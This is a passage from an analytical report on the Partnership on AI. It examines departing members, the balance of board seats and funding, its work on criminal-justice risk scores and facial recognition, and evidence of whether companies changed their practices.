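The dates are approximate. VentureBeat, for example, still described Human Rights Watch as a member in October 2020, nine months after it disappeared from the Partnership's list. Two other organisations on the January 2020 list, the Future of Humanity Institute and the British think tank Doteveryone, have since closed. The remaining 44 of the 50 non-profits on that list were still partners in the 2025 annual report.

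Access Now is the only one of the five known to have published its reasons for leaving. The others may have left in protest, but they may also have let their membership lapse or lost the employee who went to the meetings. All five campaign for the rights of individuals or workers, often against companies and governments. Their departure made the Partnership's membership less adversarial, although the ACLU, Article 19 and WITNESS stayed.

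### Whether to leave or stay

EFF had faced this choice before, in 2013, when it resigned from the Global Network Initiative, a forum in which Google, Microsoft, Facebook and others worked with human rights groups on privacy and free expression. EFF (2013) said in its resignation letter that it had helped negotiate the forum's creation and had benefited from exchanging knowledge there. But after revelations about surveillance by the US National Security Agency, EFF no longer believed the companies could speak freely about their own security systems, so it felt unable to keep putting its name to joint statements.

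A non-profit that resigns withdraws its name and can explain why. Ben Green, an academic critic of technology companies, praised Access Now for "recognizing the power in resigning", though in this case the power was fairly small. The letter attracted press coverage and obliged Lyons to defend the Partnership's record in public. The Partnership's 2021 promise of progress reports addressed Access Now's complaint about companies, but there is no evidence that the resignation prompted it.

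A non-profit that resigns alone loses all of its access, while the companies lose very little because dozens of other respected organizations remain members. This is why Ochigame wanted universities and non-profits to leave together and form an alliance, but they never left as a group.

Leaving the Partnership also frees a campaign group's staff to apply pressure elsewhere. In June 2020, during mass protests in the United States, Amazon and Microsoft said they would temporarily stop selling facial recognition to police. The Partnership had taken no position on the technology, so public pressure that month probably did more to bring about the halts. But protests on that scale are rare, so campaign groups can't count on them.

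A member that stays can see drafts and object to them before publication. The ACLU is the most informative example because it supported bans on facial recognition while remaining a partner. One of its lawyers, Esha Bhandari, sat on the Partnership's steering committee for safety-critical AI and called its 2023 guidance on large models "a critical contribution to public discussion". She joined the Partnership's board in 2024, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025).

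Amba Kak of AI Now and Janet Haven of the research institute Data & Society also joined a steering committee that year, alongside people from Amazon Web Services and Google's charitable arm. The committee's task was to guide charitable foundations on AI, so it had little say over what companies build. Andrea Dehlendorf of United for Respect, a group that organises retail workers, had earlier told the Partnership on AI that another committee was a valuable forum for debating AI's impact on workers and the "structural changes" needed for a fairer economy.

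The people quoted in the Partnership's annual reports describe good discussions, but none of them names a company that changed a product because a non-profit asked it to. The Partnership chose these quotations and had good reason to include such an example.

The fact that some non-profits stayed therefore partly answers the critics. The ACLU's conduct shows that membership doesn't have to silence an organisation. But readers can't tell from the membership lists whether a group argues over every draft or hasn't attended a meeting in years, and even an active member may be there to learn what companies are planning, with little hope of changing it.

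The Partnership could publish the names of those who contributed to each document, along with any objections they wanted to record. This would take fairly little effort and could weaken the charge that the Partnership gives companies legitimacy. A non-profit could then take part without appearing to approve of the result. Without such a record, members who disagree have to say so themselves, as the ACLU did by campaigning for bans that the Partnership would not endorse.

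## Who controls the Partnership: board seats, money and membership

Xconomy called the Partnership "industry-led" in 2017, and Ochigame's colleague wrote that no non-profit had any power in it. The Partnership calls itself independent. Its board lists and tax returns suggest that companies lack a majority of board votes but provide slightly more than half of the money.

### What the rules require

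According to the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, the bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profits. Google and DeepMind share one seat, which should alternate between them every year. The board must approve every application to join. Companies that join make a yearly financial contribution, but the Partnership does not state the amount. Non-profits do not have to contribute.

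If the board decides by simple majority, either the company directors or the non-profit directors can block a proposal by voting together, but neither group can pass one without support from the other. The companies could therefore act together to keep a critic out of the Partnership, though there is no sign that they have. The board let in Access Now, and AI Now is still a partner.

The board approves the Partnership's overall research plan and strategy, but directors do not decide the substance or outcome of individual projects. The Partnership on AI says this rule stops directors from dictating results, even when a recommendation goes against the founding companies' profits. The rule should help prevent a director from deleting an awkward paragraph. It does less to limit directors' influence over which subjects are studied, because the board approves the plan that the projects come from.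 The rule also does not apply to company staff on the steering committees.

The governance page does not explain how the Partnership chooses its directors. If sitting directors pick their successors, companies would have a say in who fills the non-profit seats, and equal numbers of company and non-profit directors would be weaker evidence of balanced control than they seem.

### Counting the directors

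The table compares the parity rule with who actually served. The counts for 2018 and 2022 come from tax returns collected in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*. The count for about 2021 comes from the Partnership on AI's *Meet the Team*, and the latest comes from its *Our Team*, which matches the names in the 2024 return.

| Date | From companies | From non-profits | What the count assumes |
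|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 6 | 6 | OpenAI was a non-profit |
| 2018 | 6 | 3 | The treasurer and secretary had no vote |
| About 2021 | 6 | 6 | Google and DeepMind count once, and the Partnership's own head counts as a non-profit director |
| 2022 | 5 | 6 | The BBC is a non-profit |
| 2024 to mid-2025 | 9 | 9 | The BBC is a non-profit and OpenAI is a company |

If ProPublica's list is complete, companies had twice as many directors as non-profits in 2018. Campus Technology's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* (2017) reported that Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, had joined the first board. He and two academics were missing from the 2018 return, while all six company seats were full. New non-profit directors appear in the next return, so the Partnership was most likely slow to replace those who had left. In 2022 non-profits had slightly more directors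 than companies, and nobody from Amazon was listed.

The latest count of nine directors each for companies and non-profits depends on how one classifies two organisations. It includes the BBC among the non-profits, although the BBC is a public broadcaster and the Partnership on AI's headline announcing its new board leaders in 2026 named it separately from "the Nonprofit Sector". The count treats OpenAI as a company, but the Partnership's 2023 annual report listed it under civil society, which would give non-profits ten directors and companies eight. Nine each seems the most sensible reading, but the rule isn't very strong if it can be satisfied so easily by relabelling organisations.

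The board has changed since then. In August 2025 the Partnership on AI announced three replacements: Helen King of Google DeepMind for Ben Coppin of DeepMind, Roslyn Docktor of IBM for Francesca Rossi, and Christina Colclough for William Covington of the University of Washington. Colclough, who had praised the Partnership in 2019 on behalf of UNI Global Union, now runs The Why Not Lab, an advisory group on workers' rights. These changes would preserve the balance, but the Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* names only King and Colclough as new directors, so it is unclear whether Docktor took up her seat.

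The companies have also kept their seats more consistently than the outside organisations, which the totals don't show. All six companies with seats in 2017 still had them on the 2024–25 roster, although most of their original representatives had gone. When Eric Horvitz of Microsoft left in 2024, his colleague Natasha Crampton joined in the same round of appointments, which also enlarged the board. Of the six outside organisations on the first board, only the ACLU still had a non-profit seat, while OpenAI remained on the board but was now among the companies.

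In practice, the large companies have had close to permanent seats, apart from Amazon's apparent gap in 2022, while most non-profits have had temporary ones. A company's new director can ask a predecessor at the same company what happened in the last three years of meetings, which a law professor replacing a foundation officer cannot easily do. But turnover also brings in people with fewer old loyalties, such as Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, who said he wanted to represent African researchers.

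One seat has not closely followed the published rule of yearly rotation. DeepMind's Thore Graepel appears in the 2020 return and Google's Greg Corrado in the 2021 return, which fits the rule, but Coppin then appears for three years running. The arrangement mattered more when Google and DeepMind ran separate AI research groups, and King works for the combined Google DeepMind.

### The chair and the frontier developers

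People from the largest technology companies chaired the Partnership for nearly all of its first decade. Horvitz of Microsoft led the board for about seven years and Jerremy Holland of Apple for nearly two and a half. Jatin Aythora of the BBC took over in March 2026 and is the first chair not from a technology company.

The other offices moved away from the companies sooner. Verity Harding of DeepMind was the first treasurer, but by 2023 the treasurer was Angela Kane of the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, and the secretary was Covington. Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation had been vice-chair from the start. When he stepped down from that post in 2023, the Partnership appointed two vice-chairs, Joelle Pineau of Meta and Aythora. Since March 2026 the vice-chairs have been Premkumar Natarajan of the bank Capital One, who earlier sat on the board for Amazon, and Nicol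 Turner Lee, a researcher who founded the AI Equity Lab.

The Partnership's 2024–25 board included people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which all develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. King's appointment kept Google DeepMind on the board, but the Partnership has not confirmed in later announcements whether the other four still have seats.

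Anthropic has no seat on the board and is not listed as a partner in the Partnership on AI's 2025 annual report, although Amodei, who sat on the first board, went on to co-found and run the company. The board therefore gives some frontier developers a say over the Partnership's strategy, while Anthropic, also a major developer, has no formal connection with it.

### What the tax returns show

American charities of this size disclose their income, spending and directors in a yearly return called Form 990. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from ProPublica's collection of these returns. "Net assets" means what the Partnership owned minus what it owed at the end of the year.

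| Year | Revenue | Spending | Surplus or deficit | Net assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.5 | 0.8 | +6.6 | 6.6 |
| 2018 | 10.2 | 3.0 | +7.3 | 13.9 |
| 2019 | 6.1 | 7.2 | −1.1 | 12.8 |
| 2020 | 7.7 | 8.5 | −0.8 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 6.0 | 8.5 | −2.5 | 9.6 |
| 2022 | 6.6 | 8.0 | −1.4 | 8.1 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 8.0 | −1.5 | 6.6 |
| 2024 | 9.0 | 8.4 | +0.7 | 7.2 |

Over the eight years, the Partnership took in about $59.6 million and spent about $52.4 million, which left $7.2 million at the end of 2024.

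The early surpluses aren't surprising, because the founding companies and Apple supported the Partnership with multi-year grants and it had hardly any staff to pay in 2017. The later deficits came partly from spending that money as intended. But five deficits in a row, totalling $7.3 million, used up more than half of the reserves. At the end of 2018 the Partnership had enough to cover nearly two years of spending at the next year's rate, but by the end of 2023 it had enough for about ten months.

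The 2024 surplus stopped the decline in the Partnership's reserves but didn't restore them. The Partnership employed 28 people that year, compared with 38 in 2020. Pay and benefits made up about $5.8 million of its $8.4 million in spending, according to the Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024. Because most of its spending goes on staff, the Partnership couldn't absorb a large loss of income for long without dismissing people.

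As of June 2026, ProPublica's collection had no tax return from the Partnership for 2025. This is unsurprising, because the Partnership signed its 2024 return only in November 2025.

### Who pays

The Partnership on AI reports that 53% of its 2025 funding came from companies and 47% from philanthropy. Its annual report does not give the total in dollars or the amount from each company. If gifts totaled $8.4 million in 2025, as they did in 2024, companies gave about $4.4 million.

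The 2024 return gives some idea of how much the Partnership relies on large donors. To remain a public charity, it must show that its support is broad enough, and it may count gifts from any one private donor only up to 2% of its total support over five years. For 2020 to 2024, that limit was about $700,000 per donor. Gifts above the limit came to $15.0 million of the $33.3 million total.

Large donors therefore gave more than 45% of the money, because the $15.0 million excludes the first $700,000 from each. Ten such donors, for example, would have given about $22 million, or two-thirds of the total. The return's calculation doesn't identify them, but they were not all companies. The MacArthur Foundation's *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society* lists grants of $800,000 in 2020 and $750,000 in 2022, which together put MacArthur well over the $700,000 limit.

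MacArthur has given the Partnership about $3.3 million since 2017, nearly all of it for general operations, and its officer Sears was on the board until 2024. The Ford Foundation has also funded the Partnership and supplied a director. Foundations can therefore combine money and votes much as companies do, but they don't sell AI products, so they have less reason to want weak recommendations about such products.

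### Votes, money and the threat to leave

A company could influence the Partnership through its vote on the board, its money, or a threat to leave. The published safeguards limit the first of these fairly well. Even if every company director voted the same way, they would normally lack a majority because the board has equal numbers of company and other directors, and the rule about projects keeps directors out of the drafting.

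The Partnership on AI does not let companies earmark their main funding, that is, choose what it pays for. This is its main financial safeguard against companies gaining undue influence over its agenda or a particular programme. It always treats this funding as general support, which is legally a charitable gift and not payment for a service. A company that dislikes a project on workers' rights, for example, cannot insist that its money go elsewhere.

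At the end of 2020, donors had restricted the use of only about $1.3 million of the Partnership's $12.0 million in net assets, according to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for that year. The staff had real freedom over how to spend the rest.

But an organization can depend on a donor even when the donor's gifts are not earmarked. Losing a project's donor can end that project, but general support helps pay everyone's salary. Staff who know this may soften a recommendation without anyone asking them to. Rules about how this year's gift is used cannot guarantee next year's gift, which matters more when reserves are thin.

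If all the companies stopped paying at once, the Partnership would lose about $4.4 million a year, assuming 2024 levels of gifts and spending and the 2025 split. Without cuts, it would exhaust its reserves in roughly two years. Losing one company would cost it much less. These sums are trivial to firms of this size, so a company would feel almost no financial pressure either to stay or to leave.

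More philanthropic money would help. In May 2026 the Partnership on AI (2026) announced a $500,000 grant from Humanity AI, a fund to which MacArthur, Ford and other foundations have committed $500 million over five years. The grant covers only about three weeks of the Partnership's spending, but the whole fund is more than eight times what the Partnership took in between 2017 and 2024, so foundations could replace the corporate share if they wanted to.

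In October 2025 the Partnership set up the SAIGE Council, a standing group of researchers and other experts who advise it internally on the independence and rigour of its work. The council could tell staff that a draft is too favourable to companies, but it can only advise, and it doesn't change who funds the Partnership.

Foundations and advisers can do little about a company's power to leave. If a large developer left, the Partnership would lose some income and access to the people it most needs to persuade. Staff might take this into account even if no company threatens to leave. There is no public evidence that any company has used such a threat to change a document, but this kind of influence would leave very little evidence.

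"Industry-led" was a fair description of the Partnership in 2017, when the founding companies had just chosen its purposes and supplied its leaders. It is too strong for 2026, when the chair comes from the BBC, philanthropy provides nearly half the money and the board is, as far as outsiders can tell, balanced. "Independent" is also too strong, because although the Partnership can publish something that one corporate member dislikes, it would struggle to keep working if most of them disliked what it published.

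## A test case: the dispute over jail risk scores, 2018–2020

In April 2019 the Partnership published its first research report, a critique of the software that American courts were using to help decide whom to jail before trial. The Partnership listed the report as "signature" work in its annual report for 2019. Ochigame, who saw an early draft at the MIT Media Lab, cited the same project as evidence that the Partnership served its corporate members. The case is unusually informative because people outside the Partnership's staff read a draft, objected in writing, and later made some of those objections public.

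### How a score could keep someone in jail

A risk assessment tool is a statistical model that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. Its developers study the records of past defendants, find which facts tended to accompany those outcomes, and give each fact a weight. Court staff enter a new defendant's details, such as age, criminal history and answers to a questionnaire, and the tool combines them into a score. Many tools convert the score into a rank from 1 to 10, or into "low", "medium" or "high" risk.

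Reformers hoped that scores could replace cash bail, which keeps unconvicted defendants in jail if they can't afford a deposit. California's Senate Bill 10, which the governor signed on 28 August 2018, would have abolished cash bail from October 2019 and required courts to use risk tools.

The Judicial Council of California's *Criminal Procedure* (2018) explains how the law would have worked. Most people arrested for misdemeanours would go free within 12 hours without a score. People arrested for felonies, and some arrested for misdemeanours, would get a score within 24 hours. With some exceptions, officials would have to release low-risk people and could release or hold medium-risk ones, but nobody could release a high-risk person before the first court appearance. To keep someone in jail after that, a prosecutor would have to request a hearing and a judge would have to find clear and convincing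 evidence that no conditions of release would be enough.

A high score could therefore almost automatically keep someone in jail for a short time, but not for the whole period before trial. The Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, also proposed that judges give the score "significant weight" without treating it as decisive. They were to remember that a tool describes groups and can't predict what one person will do. The council invited comments on these rules until 14 December 2018.

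### The draft that Media Lab researchers rejected

In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a joint statement to the council. In a message quoted by The Intercept, they wrote that there was "room to impact this legislation". This was somewhat at odds with the Partnership's promise at its launch not to lobby, although answering a public consultation is a fairly mild form of influence. Ochigame accepted that it might not legally count as lobbying.

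The draft proposed minimum requirements for using the tools responsibly. One of Ochigame's colleagues objected that it seemed to "validate the use" of risk assessment by presenting the problem as a technical one that better datasets could solve.

The Media Lab researchers doubted that any dataset could solve the problem. Developers build the tools from records of arrests and convictions, which depend partly on where police patrol and whom they stop. If police arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, a tool will rate that group as riskier. Judges may then jail more of its members, which adds to the records that developers use for the next tool. A coalition that included Black Lives Matter called this a "feedback-loop of racial profiling". Even perfect data would not settle the political question of whether a state should jail people for what a formula predicts they might do.

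Joichi Ito complained that the Partnership watered down the lab's views. He was referring to the lab's attempts to stop the use of algorithms that didn't seem to work well, such as bail scores.

The staff had some excuse for the draft's narrow focus, because Senate Bill 10 was already law and the council was asking how judges should use the scores, not whether they should. But other members, including the AI Now Institute and Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and justice, went further in the same consultation. Upturn's *Proposed California Rules of Court 4.10 and 4.40* (2018), signed by seven organisations, argued that a tool can show only that a defendant resembles a higher-risk group, and that a court must still ask whether that particular person needs to be in jail. Another signatory warned in The Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights, Digital, Community Groups Raise Serious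 Concerns About California Proposed Rules* (2018) that the rules could worsen racial disparities.

Human Rights Watch, then also a partner, separately sent its *Comments on Proposed California Judicial Council Rules 4.10 and 4.40* (2018), which pointed out that many committed supporters of pretrial reform had strongly opposed the law. A statement that the whole Partnership could sign was always likely to be milder than what these members would write on their own.

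### The ten requirements

The Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* appeared on 26 April 2019. Between 30 and 40 of its more than 80 partners had suggested changes or written parts of it, and the Partnership warned readers not to treat it as the view of any one member. It set out ten requirements, which it called "largely unfulfilled":

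1. The data behind a tool must measure what the tool is supposed to predict.
2. Developers must measure and reduce bias in the model.
3. A tool must not merge different predictions, such as missing court and committing a crime, into one score.
4. Users must be able to understand a prediction and how the tool produced it.
5. A tool must show how uncertain its predictions are.
6. Judges, lawyers and court staff must have training in the tool's limits.
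7. Policymakers must make sure that the tool reflects public policy goals.
8. Outside researchers must be able to examine the design and training data.
9. Courts must keep records that allow defendants to challenge their scores.
10. Local authorities must monitor and audit the tool once it is in use.

The first requirement is probably the hardest to meet. Nobody has a full record of who commits crimes, so developers use arrests as a substitute. But police are much more likely to arrest black Americans than white Americans for possessing marijuana, although the two groups use it at similar rates. The Partnership suggested correcting for this with separate evidence, such as surveys of crime victims, and then testing whether the correction worked. It knew of no tool whose developers did both.

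The second requirement involves choosing between definitions of fairness. Suppose 40 of 100 defendants in group A will be arrested again, and 24 of 100 in group B. A tool labels 50 people in group A and 10 in group B as high risk. In both groups, 60% of the people with that label are arrested again, compared with 20% of everyone else. The label means the same thing in each group, which statisticians call calibration within groups.

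But 60 people in group A will not be arrested again, and the tool labels 20 of them, or one in three, as high risk. In group B it wrongly labels only 4 of 76, or about one in nineteen. When groups have different arrest rates, a tool generally can't keep both the meaning of the label and the rate of false alarms the same across them. The Partnership described the choice between the two definitions as a matter of law, policy and ethics and didn't make it, but it advised courts to avoid tools that did extremely badly on either.

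Some problems come from how people read the scores. A judge might assume that the top level of a five-point scale means a risk of at least 80%. In a study of one federal tool that the Partnership cited, only 35% of defendants at the top level missed court or were arrested again before trial.

As a general principle, the Partnership opposed using scores alone to detain anyone. It was more willing to accept using them to speed up release, because a mistaken release doesn't put someone in jail without a hearing. The distinction is sensible, but it doesn't help someone with a high score who stays in jail while others go home.

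### A comparison with other reforms

The Partnership described four baselines against which a policymaker could judge a tool: perfect fairness, the most fairness the available data allow, current judges and procedures, and other possible reforms. It thought perfect fairness unlikely in any institution. It preferred the comparison with other reforms and urged legislatures and courts to use that baseline whenever they could.

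This preference matters because a tool could be fairer than cash bail and still be a poor choice. Some defendants miss court because they have no transport, for example, and a city could offer them a lift instead of calculating their risk of not appearing. Civil rights groups had made a broader version of this argument. The Leadership Conference's *Pretrial Risk Assessments* urges jurisdictions to end money bail and release most defendants without any such tool.

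The report therefore answered part of the Media Lab's objection. The Partnership also argued that choosing where "high risk" begins is a policy decision, because it determines how many people go to jail, and that the people who build the tools shouldn't make it alone. This makes it hard to argue that the Partnership treated the whole matter as technical, at least by April 2019.

### How far the text moved

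The draft is not public, so any comparison with the final statement depends on Ochigame's account. According to The Intercept, the staff responded to criticism by noting in the final statement that many experts thought it unjust to detain anyone on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame called this a "meek concession".

Almost the same sentence appears in the Partnership on AI's *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards* (2019), the press release for the report, so the statement to the council seems to have grown into the larger document. Ochigame didn't mention the stronger sentence just before it, in which the Partnership wrote that an "overwhelming majority" of the experts it consulted thought current tools were not ready for decisions to incarcerate people. The Partnership recommended that policymakers either avoid the tools for such decisions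 or find ways to resolve the ten requirements through future standards.

Ochigame was right that the rule about scores alone required fairly little. The council's own proposal already stated that a score was not decisive, and Senate Bill 10 already required a hearing before anyone could be detained until trial. But the verdict on current tools went much further. It isn't clear whether that verdict was already in the draft or was added partly because of the objections.

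Peter Eckersley, who helped convene the work, wrote on his web page about the report that the partners agreed on what risk-scoring tools would have to achieve before being used, but reached no consensus on whether using them would ever be appropriate. Some partners doubted that anyone could ever collect adequate data. Others objected in principle to jailing one person because of how similar people had behaved. According to VentureBeat, some members thought an algorithm could do better than biased judges.

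Because the Partnership's report was a list of requirements, people who disagreed about the tools could support the same text. An opponent could read the list as conditions that no tool would meet, and a developer could read it as a plan for improvement. Both readings appeared within days. Logan Koepke of Upturn said in the press release that, to his organisation's knowledge, no American jurisdiction was close to meeting the requirements. Four days after publication, Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy behind a widely used tool called the Public Safety Assessment, issued its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI’s Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019). It agreed with the Partnership's principles and continued to defend validated risk assessments.

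Consensus probably softened the conclusion, since several partners had publicly taken firmer positions. Outsiders can't tell who argued for what, or whether the companies were responsible for the softening, because the Partnership's researcher Alice Xiang declined to tell VentureBeat which organisations had contributed.

The companies still got much of the credit. Bloomberg attributed the position to them in its headline, *Major Tech Firms Come Out Against Police Use of AI Algorithms*, although the Partnership had warned against attributing it to any member. This is a small example of the legitimation that critics had described. Bloomberg did qualify the credit by mentioning that Amazon sold facial recognition.

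### Looking for an effect

There is no good evidence that the report changed a decision by a court or legislature. In its annual report for 2019, the Partnership quotes Bloomberg's coverage but names no jurisdiction that stopped using a tool or changed how it used one.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 36* (2019), which the governor approved that October, made it a legal duty to provide much the same openness and auditing that the Partnership had asked for. Local agencies had to test their tools for accuracy and bias at least every three years and publish how each tool weighs its items. The Judicial Council had to report every year on outcomes and possible biases.

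The timing makes the Partnership an unlikely cause. The California Legislature's earlier version of the bill shows that its sponsors introduced it on 3 December 2018, almost five months before the report appeared. In its letter *Senate Bill 36 (Hertzberg)* (2019), the Judicial Council of California told the governor that it had worked closely with the bill's author and sponsors on amendments. The report could still have influenced some of the later changes, but neither the final law nor the council's letter credits it. Legislators declared in the law that properly validated tools could be useful "if used correctly", a more hopeful view than the Partnership's.

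Senate Bill 10 never took effect. The bail bond industry paid for a campaign to put the law to a referendum, which suspended it in January 2019. On 3 November 2020 voters rejected the law by 9,358,226 votes to 7,232,380, or 56.4% to 43.6%, according to GameTimePA's *2020 California Proposition 25* (2020).

The strongest critics of risk scores wanted the law rejected, but its rejection should not be counted as a success for the Partnership. Bail companies opposed the law to protect their business, while civil rights groups objected to the scores, and the vote totals don't show which argument persuaded people. The vote also kept cash bail, as KQED's *Voters Reject Proposition 25, Preserving Cash Bail in California* (2020) reported. Voters could choose only between cash bail and risk scores, not the other reforms that the Partnership had wanted policymakers to consider.

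The referendum didn't remove the tools either. EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020) noted that parts of the state already used them. The Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release* page has validation studies for four tools, including the Public Safety Assessment. In September 2025, more than six years after the Partnership had called such tools unready, the council defended them in its *Senate Floor Alert* (2025). It opposed a bill on automated decisions partly because the bill would stop courts from using pretrial tools, which the council described as "generally accurate".

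### A firmer line on PATTERN

The Partnership was blunter about PATTERN, a federal tool that estimates a prisoner's risk of another arrest. *Reprogramming Recidivism* (Cyphert, 2020) explains that the First Step Act of 2018 directed the attorney general to develop a tool for deciding who could qualify for early release. On 26 March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, Attorney General William Barr told the Bureau of Prisons to also consider PATTERN scores when deciding which prisoners to move to home confinement. Prisoners with a score above "minimum" would not get priority.

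The Partnership on AI's *Why PATTERN Should Not Be Used*, published at the end of April, called this "unsound policy". Developers had not designed or tested PATTERN to predict what people would do if they went home early during a pandemic. Its general score counted arrests for minor offences as if they showed a danger to the public, and it ignored illnesses that made the virus more deadly. A young prisoner with diabetes and several petty convictions could therefore miss out on priority. When the paper appeared, the bureau had moved only 1,576 of more than 140,000 prisoners at risk.

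Racial disparities in the scores made the problem worse. An earlier version of PATTERN had given the minimum score to 7% of African American men and 30% of white men, according to the Partnership on AI's *Taking a Stand Against AI Misuse*. Using that score to decide who could leave prison was likely to expose more black prisoners to infection.

The Partnership's staff and research fellows wrote the statement and said it didn't reflect any member's views. They could probably be firmer because they didn't need 30 or 40 organisations to agree. But it was also easier to criticise a single tool that officials were using for the wrong purpose. The staff acknowledged that PATTERN might still be useful for its original purpose of guiding programmes for prisoners, so they weren't calling for an end to such scores.

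The Leadership Conference had already objected in a letter to Barr on 3 April, about four weeks earlier. Upturn's *Why PATTERN shouldn't determine "priority release" during COVID* reported that more than 150 organisations had asked him to withdraw the guidance. The justice department still gave priority only to people with minimum scores, according to ACLU's *Don't Let the Math Distract You*. In its later account, the Partnership did not claim to have affected the policy.

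### Facial recognition

Ochigame argued that the Partnership was free to criticise risk scores because the market was too small and the technology too controversial for any of its major companies to sell them for pretrial decisions. Facial recognition offers a better test of whether the Partnership would criticise its funders' products, because the market was much larger and, according to The Intercept, all the founding companies operated in it.

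The Partnership held workshops on facial recognition from September 2019 and published *Understanding Facial Recognition Systems* in February 2020. The paper, a clear technical introduction, distinguishes verification, which checks a face against one known person, from identification, which searches for a match among many. It also explains that someone has to choose how similar two faces must be to count as a match. A lower threshold produces more false matches, while a higher one misses more real ones.

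The Partnership acknowledged that these systems could amplify threats to civil liberties and human rights. But it wrote that specific policy recommendations on their use were "out of the scope of this paper" and instead offered policymakers a list of questions to ask. It set no minimum requirements like those it had set for risk scores, and it did not say whether the systems were ready for police use.

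Some members wanted to go further than the Partnership did. In the Partnership's *Industry and Civil Society Organizations Demystify Facial Recognition Systems* (2020), Access Now welcomed the definitions but also asked for red lines. Anna Bacciarelli of Amnesty International described a shared language as a first step towards regulation and other safeguards.

The difference has innocent explanations. Xiang told VentureBeat that the Partnership chose criminal justice for its first report because a person's liberty was at stake and because governments were making the decisions, but both reasons also apply to police use of facial recognition. Partners' disagreement about facial recognition could also explain it, but they had disagreed about risk scores and still managed to write requirements.

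The PATTERN statement further weakens the excuse that members disagreed. The staff issued it in their own name about ten weeks after the facial recognition paper, and condemned the use of a tool without asking members to endorse the criticism. They could have condemned a particular police use of facial recognition in the same way. The Partnership is not known to have taken an equally firm line in these years against a product that its corporate funders sold. That fits Ochigame's explanation well, though it doesn't prove that any company asked for restraint.

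## Whether companies changed what they did

Courts and prison officials had no tie to the Partnership, so they had little reason to follow its advice. Its own members should be easier to influence. In 2020 Terah Lyons could point only to small changes in what companies did, and she declined to name the companies behind most of them. The Partnership has since published much more detail, including companies' explanations of their own decisions.

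### A ladder of evidence

A company can support guidance it doesn't follow, or it may already have been doing what the guidance recommends. It helps to rank the possible evidence of change from weakest to strongest. Suppose a company makes an image generator, and the Partnership recommends that such tools mark their output as AI-generated.

1. **Endorsement:** the company publicly supports the recommendation.
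2. **Citation:** the company refers to it in a document about its own product.
3. **Reported use:** the company, perhaps with the Partnership's help, describes how it applied the recommendation.
4. **Verified use:** someone independent of both examines the product and confirms the description.
5. **Changed conduct:** the company marks its images because of the recommendation, and would otherwise have done so later, differently or not at all.

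It is hardest to show that the guidance changed what a company did, because nobody can observe what the company would have done without it. A practice older than the guidance can't be a result of it. When a practice changed after the guidance came out, a new law or pressure from customers may also explain the change.

According to the Partnership on AI, Meta cited the Partnership's norms for publishing research when it released the language model OPT-175B in 2022.

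### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

The Partnership's work on AI-generated media began in 2019 with the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a Facebook competition for software that could spot faked videos. The Partnership led the competition's governance and worked with the BBC and WITNESS on the subject. In 2020, Lyons gave companies' participation in the contest as the example of the Partnership's influence.

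On the ladder, joining a contest is close to endorsement. The contest may have affected what participants believed more than what they did. Leibowicz interviewed some of them about five years later for *Regulating Reality* (2025). One, from civil society, was surprised by how little detection had improved since the contest. Another, from a media organisation, had concluded that it would be "unethical to deploy deepfake detectors", apparently because forgers can learn to evade them. Deciding not to rely on a weak tool can be valuable, but it is hard to trace in a company's products.

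### Where the C2PA standard came from

The Partnership on AI states in its chronology that members "envisioned" the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) at the Partnership's third all-partners meeting, in 2019, and that their conversations inspired the coalition's creation. C2PA writes a technical standard for recording where an image, video or sound file came from and how people have edited it.

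C2PA's founding announcement (C2PA 2021) described it as a union of two projects: the Content Authenticity Initiative, led by Adobe, and Project Origin, led by Microsoft and the BBC. A short history on C2PA's website names the same two projects and dates both to 2019. Neither text mentions the Partnership.

Microsoft (2021) gave the Partnership a modest role in the founding of Project Origin. In early 2019, after a meeting at Davos about deepfakes, a Microsoft executive sketched a way to authenticate media and asked company researchers to develop it. Microsoft found a willing partner in the BBC. It had come to know people at The New York Times and the Canadian broadcaster CBC through a working group at the Partnership, and was "delighted to discover" that they were also thinking about provenance. The four organisations then founded the project.

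In their prototype, a publisher cryptographically signs a digital fingerprint of a video when releasing it, and the signature and fingerprint go into a ledger. A viewer's browser checks the file against the ledger and shows whether it is certified. If someone has altered the video, the fingerprints no longer match.

Adobe's project started separately. According to Adobe's *Introducing the Content Authenticity Initiative* (2019), the company launched it that November with The New York Times and Twitter. *Protecting Public Discourse from AI-Generated Mis/Disinformation*, the Partnership on AI's account of an early workshop, lists both as participants, along with all four founders of Project Origin. So the Partnership brought together many of the organizations behind the two projects while they were forming their plans.

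"Envisioned" is still too strong. Microsoft had its design before it began working with the broadcasters and the newspaper, and the Times was in both projects by the end of 2019, so the two groups would probably have found each other anyway. In *Together*, Horvitz (2024) briefly retold the standard's origins without mentioning the Partnership, although he chaired its board when both projects began.

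The evidence indicates that the Partnership introduced Microsoft to two of its three partners in Project Origin. That may have saved them time, and even a small share of the credit for C2PA is worth having, because by February 2024 the coalition had nearly 100 member companies, and OpenAI, Meta and Google had just announced that they would join. But any benefit came from bringing companies together, which doesn't show that they follow the guidance the Partnership writes.

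### What the synthetic media framework asks for

The 2023 framework on synthetic media is a better test of that, because organisations signed up to it by name. The first ten supporters included OpenAI, the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, the dating app Bumble, and three companies that make synthetic video or voices: Synthesia, D-ID and Respeecher.

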